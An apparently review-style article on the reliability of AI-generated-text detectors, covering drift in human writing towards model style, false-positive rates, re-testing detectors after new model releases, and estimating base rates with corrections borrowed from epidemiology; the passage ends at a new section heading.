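In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in nearly 1.3 million abstracts from the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "intricate", became more common after its release. They began to decline in April 2024, within weeks of researchers naming them as signs of AI. "Significant", which had attracted less attention, kept rising. Geng and Trotta think authors kept using models but removed the words that might give them away. That is plausible, but word counts would look much the same if authors had started using the words in their own writing and then dropped them out of embarrassment.

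They also ran Binoculars, the perplexity-based detector, on 1,000 paper abstracts from each year between 2018 and 2025. Its average score didn't change over time, but this isn't reassuring, because in the same test its scores hardly changed even after GPT-4o-mini had revised the abstracts.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyses a longer record, the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The typical paper's average word length stayed between 5.0 and 5.4 characters until 2020, then rose to 5.8 by 2026. The estimated start of the rise is 2021 or 2022. Authors submitted the 2021 papers in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so something other than chatbots must have started the rise. One possible cause is that CHI abolished page limits in 2021.

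Style changed as well as subject matter. Kosch and colleagues used a classifier to tell papers from 2021–2023 apart from papers from 2024–2026 using only the frequencies of function words such as "of", "this" and "while", and it reached an AUC of 0.864. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random later paper above a random earlier one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The same test around 2014 gave only 0.581. But the study didn't follow individual authors, and CHI grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026. The later papers may differ because authors used models, because they picked up the models' style, or because many of the authors were new.

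*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) comes closer to showing a cause. It compares 37,000 papers on language technology from the two years before and after ChatGPT's release with 3,000 human passages that a model had improved. Word use and style changed in broadly the same ways in both sets, which the paper presents as a sign of growing AI use. The match connects the change to models, but it can't show whether writers used a model or learned the style from reading a model's prose, because both would produce the same features.

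### Unscripted speech

Spontaneous speech gives a cleaner test than writing because people can't paste a model's words into it. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended) examined 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier with about 90% accuracy had labelled unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers forecast its use from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

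In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was 44% above the forecast 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports. "Delve" later fell to 15% below the forecast in science and technology, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common.

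Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time. This shows that people can pick up words directly from a chatbot, at least for a few minutes.

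Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a weaker effect in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, using equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each podcast. The use of 20 words associated with AI rose by about 23% on average, while the use of their synonyms rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant. The 23% average gives rare words nearly as much weight as common ones. The combined frequency of the 20 words rose by only 4%, from about 214 to 223 uses per million, because several of the common ones, including "crucial" and "realm", declined. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

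These two studies separate absorbed style from AI use, except for some scripted episodes that may have slipped through. But they aren't enough to infer that detectors will falsely flag much more human writing. Even after its rise, "delve" occurred only about four times per million words in the smaller study, and neither study ran a detector.

### A detector trained in 2010

In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) avoided the problem of unknown authorship by imagining that chatbots had spread just after 2010. In that scenario, a developer could trust only text from 2010 or earlier to be human. The researchers could then test the resulting detector on abstracts from up to 2020, which people almost certainly wrote.

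The researchers took scientific abstracts from every second year between 2010 and 2020. Four recent language models summarised each abstract and wrote an AI version from the summary. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 2,500 human abstracts from 2010 and 2,500 AI ones. For each later year, they tested it sentence by sentence on 2,000 abstracts it had not seen, half of them human and half AI.

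The detector correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020, so its false-positive rate nearly doubled, from 14.1% to 26.6%, although nobody had changed the detector. Its scores for AI sentences stayed fairly stable, so the decline harmed human writers. With a sensitivity of 90% and a base rate of 10%, precision would have dropped from 41% to 27%.

Ren and colleagues also tested a common method that uses word frequencies to estimate how much of a collection is AI-written. They trained it on 2010 data and applied it to abstracts from 2010 and 2020. It estimated that AI wrote 2.3% of the sentences in the 2010 abstracts and 15.1% in the 2020 abstracts. The true share was practically zero in both years.

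The size of these errors probably doesn't carry over to commercial detectors. A false-positive rate of 14% is far too high for judging individuals even before any drift, and a single sentence gives a detector little evidence. Commercial developers also train on far more varied text. Ren and colleagues trained their own detectors on 2020 data and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The estimated growth in AI use was more than three times the estimate from their drift-resistant method. The commercial detector Pangram 3.3.2 gave an estimate close to the lower figure. Nobody knows the true figure for those years, but the agreement suggests that broad training has limited the problem so far.

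The decade from 2010 to 2020 included only ordinary changes in language and subject matter. Anything people pick up from chatbots would add to those changes.

An operator with a dated archive can run a simpler version of this test by calculating the false-positive rate for each year of the control corpus. If the rate rises from 2012 to 2021, it has probably kept rising since. If it stays flat, that suggests ordinary drift in human writing isn't raising it, but the test can't show what people have learned from models since then.

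### Changes of topic and changes of style

To find out what had changed in more recent human writing, Ren and colleagues then compared sentences from AI research abstracts of 2020 and 2025. Because the authorship of the 2025 abstracts was uncertain, they kept only sentences that five of their detectors rated, on average, as more than 90% likely to be human.

GPT-5.5 drew up 256 features of content, such as references to chain-of-thought reasoning, and 256 of style, such as spelling out an acronym. It then labelled every sentence for each feature. A statistical model distinguished the two years with an AUC of 0.752 using the content features, but only 0.549, barely better than guessing, using the style features. The researchers concluded that changes in topic have so far outweighed changes in style.

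This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that people have absorbed models' style. People who have picked up a model's style write sentences that a detector is more likely to score as AI, and the 90% filter removes those sentences. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the style result as a lower bound. The topics of AI research also changed unusually fast between 2020 and 2025.

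Function words alone distinguished the recent papers much better at CHI, where nobody filtered out AI text. One would expect this if much of the visible change in style came from AI use. But a whole paper also gives a classifier far more evidence than a sentence does, so the two AUCs aren't really comparable.

A school can account for a change of topic by reusing an old essay question and comparing the new answers with the old ones, or by choosing control texts on subjects close to those it now checks. Neither step helps if the style of human writing has changed, so a change of style is harder for an operator to deal with.

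### How a rising base rate can hide the harm

If AI use grows while human writing drifts towards the style of models, an operator who tracks only precision may miss both changes. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity checks 10,000 texts before these changes and another 10,000 after them.

| | Before | After | After, if human writing had not drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 25% | 25% |
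| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| True flags | 900 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| False flags | 45 | 150 | 38 |
| Precision | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Risk to a human writer, per text | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |

Precision falls by only about one percentage point, even though each human writer's risk of being falsely flagged has quadrupled. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flag is right equal the prior odds that a text is AI-written multiplied by the likelihood ratio of a flag. The prior odds have tripled from 1:9 to 1:3, while the likelihood ratio has dropped from 180 to 45, so the odds that a flag is right fall from 20:1 to 15:1.

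An operator who investigates every flag would find that 94% are correct, and might reasonably think the detector was working as well as before. But if false flags are independent, the chance that a student who hands in 40 essays gets at least one false flag has risen from 18% to 55%.

The drop in precision would show up once the detector was used on a group with less AI writing. To catch the problem earlier, the operator has to measure the false-positive rate directly, using recent text that people are known to have written.

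### Retraining on the texts being checked

Ren and colleagues propose a method for detecting AI text when very little recent human text is available. It combines test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained detector using the unlabelled texts it is currently checking, with positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier from known examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. AI text can be the known class, because anyone can generate some with a current model.

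The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect a batch of recent texts of unknown authorship.
2. Have current models rewrite texts of the same kind, to get examples that are certainly AI-written.
3. Train a classifier to tell those examples from the batch, treating the whole batch as human for the moment.
4. Estimate how much of the batch is AI-written. The method assumes that only AI text scores above some high level. If 40% of the known AI examples score above it and 10% of the batch does, then about 10/40 of the batch, or 25%, is AI-written.
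5. Set aside the highest-scoring 25% of the batch as probable AI text, and retrain the classifier with the other 75% standing in for human text.
6. Repeat the estimate and the retraining over several rounds, then apply the classifier to other texts from the same source.

In the 2010–2020 simulation, a detector retrained like this for each year recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% of those from 2020. For a version also trained on labelled human abstracts from 2010, the rate fell from 91.1% to 85.9%, presumably because those abstracts biased it towards the older style.

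The adapted detector gave this protection but was worse than the ordinary one at catching AI text. Ren and colleagues suggest that a detector may need some labelled human writing to do well on both human and AI text. They also varied only one thing at a time, testing new models and deliberate disguise separately, whereas in practice people and models change together. Someone could also sabotage the method by submitting misleading texts to the batch.

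Half the texts in each simulated batch were AI-written, which makes the share in step 4 much easier to estimate than if only 1% were. At 1%, a small error could exceed the whole base rate. The method also needs thousands of texts, so a teacher with 30 essays can't use it, and customers of a commercial detector normally can't retrain it. Even a large platform would have to explain to users why the verdict on an essay might depend on what other people submitted that month.

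### The limit when the two kinds of writing converge

Step 4 works only while some AI text remains recognisable. If human and AI writing became identical, no method could tell them apart, however often an operator retrained it.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the distributions of AI and human writing are. For any set S of possible texts, let A(S) be the probability that an AI text falls in S and H(S) the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between A(S) and H(S) over all choices of S. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

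The texts that a detector would flag are one such set. For that set, A(S) is the detector's sensitivity s and H(S) is its false-positive rate f, so s − f can't be greater than TV. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of AI and human texts that the detector gets right, and this puts a ceiling on it:

balanced accuracy = (s + 1 − f)/2 ≤ (1 + TV)/2

No detector can have a balanced accuracy above 95% if TV is 0.9, or above 75% if TV is 0.5. These limits are the same at any base rate.

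The ceiling overstates how well detectors can perform when they need a very low false-positive rate. Suppose the scores of human and AI texts follow two normal curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold to flag 0.5% of human texts. With a TV of 0.9, the detector catches 76% of AI texts. With a TV of 0.5, it catches only 11%, and at a base rate of 10% its precision falls from 94% to 71%. If human scores rose and the operator kept the old threshold, the detector would instead flag more human texts.

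Current AI text still seems far from this point, at least when nobody tries to disguise it. Ren and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 98% for Pangram on abstracts that a model had rewritten with an ordinary prompt. By the formula, TV for that pair of sources must be about 0.96 or more, allowing for sampling error. Other pairs may be closer, since, as Schnell points out, there is no single distribution of human or AI writing. Longer texts can make detection easier, because extra words never reduce the information available to an ideal detector.

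Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, expect the gap between human and model writing to narrow as people learn from models, but not to close completely. The small changes found in speech neither confirm nor rule out this forecast.

### Where to get recent human text

It is hard to prove who wrote a recent text. Using a detector to select the human texts would be circular, because it would exclude the human texts it wrongly flags, which the sample is meant to reveal. Ren and colleagues say that even in discussions with prominent companies they learned of no solution except paying people to write.

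Paid writing has its own bias because people write differently for a fee than for a course or a journal. Writers paid by the piece also have a reason to use AI secretly, so someone has to supervise them or record how they write the text. A keystroke record helps, but it can't rule out that the writer retyped a model's answer from another screen.

Supervised writing, such as an exam without internet access, gives much better proof of authorship. But people write exam answers quickly, without sources and with little revision. If a detector tends to flag polished prose, its false-positive rate on exam answers will underestimate its rate on essays written at home.

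Research trials can supply similar material. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which some participants wrote essays without access to a language model. Their essays varied widely in content, while those by heavy AI users formed a tight cluster. Participants who had only asked a model for advice wrote essays closer to those written without access. Excluding everyone who consults a model could therefore make an operator's sample less realistic, especially where the rules allow such consultation. But essays for a trial share a set task, and may not resemble the texts that the operator checks.

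Volunteers who say they never use AI are easy to recruit, but they are probably the people least exposed to its style, so testing only them would miss the change the operator is looking for. Samples of unscripted speech include regular AI users, but speech is too unlike writing to give a false-positive rate for essays. Fourteen of the 34 AI-associated words that Anderson and colleagues looked for never appeared in their podcasts. Some of the transcripts also came from speech-recognition software, which is itself an AI model.

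A school or journal may do best to ask people whose work from before 2022 is on file to write something similar under supervision. Comparing each person's new text with their old one removes the effect of new authors joining, which the CHI study couldn't do. Differences between supervised and ordinary writing can still affect the comparison, so it helps to have some supervised texts from before 2022 as well.

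The number of texts needed depends on what the operator compares. An operator who counts flags needs about 500 independent texts to notice a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. They would expect 2.5 flags if the rate had not changed and 10 if it had risen. Treating six or more flags as evidence of a rise would catch a real one 93% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm if the rate had not changed.

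Comparing average scores requires far fewer texts than counting flags. If human scores are normally distributed and only their mean changes, the same rise means a shift of about half a standard deviation. Around 40 recent texts, compared with a large archive of old ones, would reveal this shift about as reliably as counting flags in the 500. This method fails if most people's scores stay the same and only a small group's move towards the threshold, or if the detector gives nearly every human text a score of zero. The operator then has to count flags.

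## Re-testing the detector when new models are released

Human writing takes years to change, but AI companies replace their models within months, and each release can lower a detector's sensitivity. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested how well 72 language models recognise AI writing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released 32 of them since February 2026, about one every nine days.

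### One detector version and one model

A claim that a detector catches 99% of AI text is shorthand. What somebody measured is that one version of the detector caught 99% of the texts that certain models wrote from certain prompts. In a real pile of texts, sensitivity is an average over the models people used:

s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here w₁ is the share of the AI texts that came from the first model, s₁ is the detector's sensitivity to that model's writing, and so on. If 60% of the AI texts come from a model that the detector catches 98% of the time, and 40% from one that it catches 34% of the time, overall sensitivity is 72%. That figure can fall without any new release if students switch to a chatbot whose writing the detector catches less often.

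Ren and colleagues measured how well detectors trained on one model's writing recognise another's. They had five language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3, each write versions of 2,500 scientific abstracts from 2020. They trained each small detector on one model's output, then tested it on individual sentences from that model and the others. In nearly every test where the training and test sentences came from the same model, the detector caught more than 89% of the AI sentences. But a detector trained on Llama's sentences caught only 55% of those by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Detectors did better when the training and test models wrote alike, as different versions of Gemini do.

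Each of these detectors was trained on text from a single model, so the 55% figure can't be used to predict how a commercial product trained on many models would perform. Broader training doesn't remove the problem, though. Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram on English AI text from several outside sources, and its sensitivity ranged from 66% to 100%. Binoculars ranged from 36% to 73%. Some of this variation may come from differences in genre and in how much of the text was AI-written.

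*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) sorts both the detecting and the writing models into three generations. The newest detectors missed 7% of texts by the oldest models, 6% of those by the middle generation and 13% of those by the newest. They flagged 3.6% of human texts. A flag from one of these detectors therefore has nearly the same likelihood ratio for the oldest models' texts (about 26) as for the newest models' (about 24). The difference is larger for a clean verdict, which lowers the odds that a text is AI-written about 13-fold if the suspected author is one of the oldest models, but only sevenfold if it is one of the newest.

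### GPT-5.4 and the ten weeks after it

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and the detector company Pangram published its own test the next day in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* (Masrour, 2026). Its detector flagged all ten texts in a first trial, which by itself shows only that sensitivity was probably above 74%. In a larger trial, it flagged 1,135 of 1,141 texts (99.5%) as fully AI-generated, although it had not been trained on GPT-5.4's output.

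When Ren and colleagues gave Pangram scientific abstracts written by GPT-5.4, it classed 34% as AI-written or AI-assisted and the rest as human. It had been nearly perfect on abstracts by older models.

Different counting rules don't explain the gap. Ren and colleagues counted "AI-assisted" verdicts and Masrour did not, so using the same rule for both would have widened it. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length may have mattered, and that their prompts and material may have been unlike anything in Pangram's training data. Masrour used Pangram's own system for generating synthetic text, so those texts were probably similar to the training data, except for the model that wrote them.

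Unfamiliar prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Pangram had detected the abstracts that the older models wrote from the same prompts. It seems to have handled a new model or new prompts, but not both at once. If so, both figures are right, and the 34% was the relevant one for a journal screening abstracts that spring.

The company's later statements also suggest the failure was real. When Pangram (2026) announced version 3.3 on 13 May, it acknowledged that its detector had passed some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. It reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and a more than fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7. Ren and colleagues found that detection of GPT-5.4 had recovered with version 3.3.2, released on 18 May.

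The update arrived almost ten weeks after GPT-5.4, but retraining can be much faster. In 2024, Pangram released a retrained detector four days after GPT-4o came out. Pangram also says it needed very little new text to fix an earlier weakness on OpenAI's o3, whose writing made up 0.17% of the new training data, with a larger share from the related o3-mini. But Pangram had to know about a problem before it could fix it, and its own test in March had found almost nothing wrong.

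Not every new model is harder to detect. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Pangram reported that it detected the model with more than 99.8% accuracy. An operator can't tell from a higher version number whether a new model will be harder to detect.

### A fall in detection that looks like a fall in AI use

Suppose 25% of the texts an operator checks are AI-written, and the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It catches 95% of the texts by older models, but 34% of those by a newly released model. The table shows what happens as writers switch to the new model while the base rate stays at 25%.

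| Share of AI texts from the new model | Sensitivity | Share flagged | Precision | False-omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 24% | 98% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% | 98% | 6% |
| 50% | 65% | 17% | 98% | 11% |
| 100% | 34% | 9% | 96% | 18% |

The share of texts flagged drops from 24% to 9%, and an operator who treats it as a measure of AI use will report that AI use has fallen by almost two thirds. Because people switch models gradually, the share would also fall gradually, as it would if AI use were really declining. Investigating the flagged texts wouldn't expose the mistake, because 96% of the flags are still correct, even though nearly one in five of the texts that passed is now AI-written.

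The same effect can hide real growth in the share of AI texts. If the base rate rose from 25% to 40% while half of the AI texts came from the new model, the flagged share would be 26%, barely higher than before.

The error reverses when the vendor updates the detector. In the table's last row, the share flagged would jump from 9% back to 24% on the day of the update, and a school might conclude that its students had suddenly started using AI. An operator who has kept the texts can run the new version on the earlier months and see whether the dip disappears. An operator without the texts can at best mark each model release and detector update on the chart.

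### How detectors did later in 2026

The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific writing, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two passages for every author, one in response to a plain request and one in that author's style, for a total of 297 AI passages of each kind.

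| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plainly prompted AI passages missed | Style-matched AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

The plainly prompted passages happen to include a test on a new model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, after the tested versions of Pangram and GPTZero, yet Pangram caught all 99 of the model's plain passages and GPTZero caught 97. With 99 passages, Pangram's true sensitivity to that model could be as low as 97%, but nothing like the March failure occurred.

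All three detectors did worst on style-matched scientific writing, missing 24% to 29% of it, compared with 1% to 5% of the fiction. Pangram and GPTZero missed the same model most often, while Originality.ai most often missed a different one.

How much this matters to an operator depends on how common style-matched text is, which nobody knows. If it made up a tenth of the AI texts, Pangram's overall sensitivity in this test would still be 99%. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict on an AI passage as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate on the style-matched passages from 10% to 6%.

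Pangram has since released a larger version, Pangram 4. By the company's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, it caught 99.66% of AI texts and missed about a sixth as many as its predecessor. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* breaks down the miss rate by the model that wrote the text, from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.6% for Grok 4.3. The spread is small in absolute terms, but the highest rate is over four times the lowest.

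Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, ran version 4.1 on AI-written documents from public benchmarks and found a sensitivity of 96.7%. The miss rate, 3.3%, is about ten times what the company had reported for version 4 on its own texts. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the benchmarks include difficult material such as Epoch AI's style-matched passages. As in March, sensitivity was higher on the company's own texts, but this time by only three percentage points.

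Desai and colleagues also found that general-purpose language models, given only a prompt, now detect AI prose about as well as Pangram does. The models' accuracy on 200 stories newer than their training data was at most 3.4% below their accuracy on the other fiction, so they weren't just relying on memorized benchmarks. They also agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of 1,000 news articles published after all the tested models had been released. This agreement is weaker evidence, because two detectors that both label a new model's articles as human will agree even though both are wrong.

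### A test for release day

An operator doesn't have to wait for the vendor or for researchers. *Synthetic Sources?*, the audit of AI search engines, provides a simple example. Its researchers noticed that the AI texts in their benchmark came from old models, so before starting they generated new ones with three recent models. *Synthetic Sources?* reports that Pangram and GPTZero caught every one. A version that an operator can repeat for each major release would run as follows:

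1. Write a standing set of prompts that ask for the kinds of text the detector checks, at their usual lengths. Real assignments are best. Keep the set private.
2. When a major model comes out, run every prompt on it, and also on an older model that the detector has caught reliably.
3. Score all the texts with the detector version in use, and record the version, the verdict and the score for each text.
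4. Calculate sensitivity separately for each genre.
5. When the vendor changes the detector, score the saved texts again, along with the control corpus of human writing.

Including an older model in the test helps explain a bad result. If the detector misses texts by both models, the cause may be the prompts or the genre. If it misses only the new model's texts, the cause is the new model. Ren and colleagues could attribute the 34% to GPT-5.4 only because they had results for older models on the same task.

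The prompts have to stay private because a developer can easily train on a published test. For this reason, the *Pangram 3.3* model card (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) warns against trusting any public benchmark as a current measure. It also separates tests on texts from the same datasets as the training data from tests on entirely new sources. Only tests on new sources resemble an operator's situation. Scoring texts through a vendor's website gives the vendor those texts, so it is sensible to generate new ones for each test and replace some of the prompts every year.

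Results by genre matter for human writing as well. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a detector for Russian text whose developers left out one group of texts at a time during training. The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the human examples in the test when the group left out was all the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek models, but 31% when it was a genre, text written for search engines.

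Recording the version matters because vendors change their detectors often, sometimes without notice. Pangram replaced version 3.3 with 3.3.1 after two days and with 3.3.2 three days later. The company said the last change might alter under 3% of verdicts, but if only 1% of the texts are AI-written, the altered verdicts could outnumber all the true positives. Version 3.3 also rescaled the detector's score, so an operator who had set a threshold on the old scale would have had to set a new one. Where a vendor allows it, the operator should keep using the same version until the new one has passed the test.

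An update can increase false positives on some human writing even when it improves sensitivity. Pangram noticed slightly more false positives in version 3.3 on human text that had gone through Google Translate, although the overall false-positive rate had fallen. A university with many translated submissions would want to know this before switching, so step 5 includes the control corpus.

A collapse like the one in March would be visible even in a small sample. Out of 20 abstracts, a detector with 95% sensitivity would catch about 19, and one with 34% sensitivity about seven. Detecting smaller declines takes more texts. With 200 texts in a genre, an operator could treat 16 or more misses as a warning. This rule would catch a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90% about 86% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity hadn't changed. Each of the 200 texts should come from a different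 prompt to keep them independent.

If the detector fails the test, its clean verdicts are no longer useful, though its flags still are. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a clean verdict lowers the odds that a text is AI-written about 20-fold when sensitivity is 95%, but by only a third when it is 34%. Until an update passes, the operator should stop treating a clean verdict as evidence that a person wrote the text, at least where writers are likely to have used the new model. The operator can run the saved texts through each update to see when the detector has recovered.

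## Estimating the current base rate

An operator who knows a detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate can estimate the base rate from the share of items it flags. The estimate applies only to the collection of items the detector checked, and one company can have several collections with very different base rates.

### Uploads, plays and listeners

The music streaming service Deezer runs its own detector of AI-generated music. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays. The base rate is therefore about 50% for someone screening uploads on a peak day, and about 2% for someone checking plays.

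Deezer causes part of this difference by keeping the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. Deezer also found that up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still holds and nearly all plays of human music are genuine, AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.5% of genuine listening.

Deezer (2026) reports an accuracy of 99.8% for the detector, but doesn't give separate error rates for AI and human music. The table uses an assumed sensitivity of 99.8% and an assumed false-positive rate of 0.2%.

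| What someone checks | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads on a peak day | 50% | 99.8% |
| All plays | 2% | 91% |
| Genuine plays | 0.3% | 60% |

The last two rows also assume that the detector errs as often on popular tracks as on obscure ones. Every play of a track gets the same verdict, so a single wrongly flagged hit could greatly lower the precision for plays while hardly changing the precision for uploads.

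Counting people who have any AI-generated music gives a higher figure than counting plays. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) cites internal Deezer data showing that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists. This is compatible with such music being a small share of tracks. If 1% of saved tracks were AI-generated, a listener with 85 randomly chosen tracks would have a 57% chance of having at least one. But false positives add up in the same way. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a listener with 420 saved tracks, all by humans, would also have a 57% chance of having at least one flagged as AI-generated.

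### Why the flagged share is biased

All of Deezer's figures are shares of flagged music, and a flagged share is not a base rate. Some flags are false, and the detector misses some of the AI items. Write q for the flagged share, with π, s and f as before for the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate. Then

q = πs + (1 − π)f

The table uses the 72% sensitivity and 4.5% false-positive rate that Visokay and colleagues found for Open Pangram on English text.

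| Base rate | Flagged share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 7.9% |
| 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 24% | 20.7% |
| 50% | 38.3% |

The flagged share equals the base rate only when the base rate is f/(1 − s + f), here 13.8%, because false positives and missed AI texts then cancel out. The flagged share is too high below that rate and too low above it. It also understates growth, rising by only s − f, or about two thirds of a percentage point, for each point the base rate rises.

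If a detector does better than chance, the flagged share q can't be lower than the false-positive rate f, so q is an upper bound on f. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applies this to results from a mass testing programme in Slovakia. It assumes the worst case, that every positive result was false, and finds the lowest upper bound among 79 counties after allowing for sampling error. An operator without a control corpus can do the same with the course or website where flags are rarest, but the resulting bound applies only to that kind of material.

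### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Subtracting f from both sides of the equation gives q − f = π(s − f), and therefore

π = (q − f)/(s − f)

The Rogan–Gladen correction, from epidemiology, estimates the base rate from the share of items flagged and the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5% flags 12% of a collection. The estimated base rate is (12 − 4.5)/(72 − 4.5), or 11.1%. If the false-positive rate is really 9%, the estimate drops to (12 − 9)/(72 − 9), or 4.8%.

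Sensitivity matters much less here. Raising the assumed sensitivity from 72% to 90% would lower the first estimate only from 11.1% to 8.8%. Overstating f by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about (1 − π)/(s − f) points, or 1.3 points in the example. Overstating s by one point lowers it by about π/(s − f) points, or 0.16 points in the example. An error in the false-positive rate matters more than an equal error in sensitivity whenever the base rate is below 50%, so an operator with limited time should measure the false-positive rate first.

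The correction has to use error rates from the same kind of material, and a mixed collection needs a separate correction for each kind. Open Pangram's false-positive rate was 28.5% on old bilingual pages and 4.5% on English-only pages. If 20% of the bilingual pages were AI-written and the detector's sensitivity was 72%, it would flag 37% of them. Correcting that figure with the English-only rate would give a base rate estimate of 48%, more than double the true 20%.

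### The Santa Clara antibody survey

When the base rate is close to the false-positive rate, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in either one can greatly distort the estimate. In a well-known example from April 2020, a Stanford team tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the Covid-19 virus. Fifty tests, or 1.5%, were positive.

The team had checked the test on samples known to be negative. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reports two false positives in 401 samples, while *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports three in 371. The first count implies a false-positive rate of 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 1.8%. The second implies 0.8%, with an interval from about 0.2% to 2.3%. Both intervals include 1.5%, so all 50 positive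 results could have been false.

The correction gives a base rate of 1.1% if the false-positive rate is 0.5% and the sensitivity is 90%, but zero if the false-positive rate is 1.5%. By contrast, *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* found that its conclusion was the same for any test sensitivity between 80% and 95%.

The team then gathered more validation data, bringing the total to 16 false positives in 3,324 known negatives. The false positive rate is still about 0.5%, but its interval narrows to between 0.3% and 0.8%. With a sensitivity of 83%, the corrected base rate is 1.2%. This matches the team's revised estimate, which *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* quotes with an interval from 0.7% to 1.8%.

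That interval was probably still too narrow, because the extra samples came from several sources and the test may have performed better on some than on others. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) allows the error rates to differ between laboratories, which widens the interval to 0.3–2.4%. For such cases, Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend a hierarchical model, which treats each laboratory's error rate as a draw from a shared distribution and estimates how much the rates vary between laboratories.

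The people surveyed may also not have been typical of the county, a problem that no correction for test errors could fix. Reweighting them to match the county's population raised the number of positives from 50 to 94, and the estimate to 2.8%. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) estimates 1.9%, with an interval from 0.09% to 3.5%.

These differences mattered because the survey had suggested that officials were detecting only one in every 50 to 85 infections. Johns Hopkins' review of the study, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, concluded that the data didn't support under-reporting on that scale, because even a modest change in the assumed false-positive rate would alter the result.

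Running an AI detector on more texts doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a poorly measured false-positive rate. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1.4% of 100,000 texts, and its operator found 5 false positives in 1,000 control texts. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, so the base rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%, even though the flagged share is known almost exactly. If the operator had instead found 100 false positives in 20,000 control texts, the range would be 0.9% to 1.1%. If the flagged share is lower than the measured false-positive rate, the estimated base rate is negative. The operator should then report that the base rate is too low to measure and give the upper end of its interval.

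### A quarter of web pages

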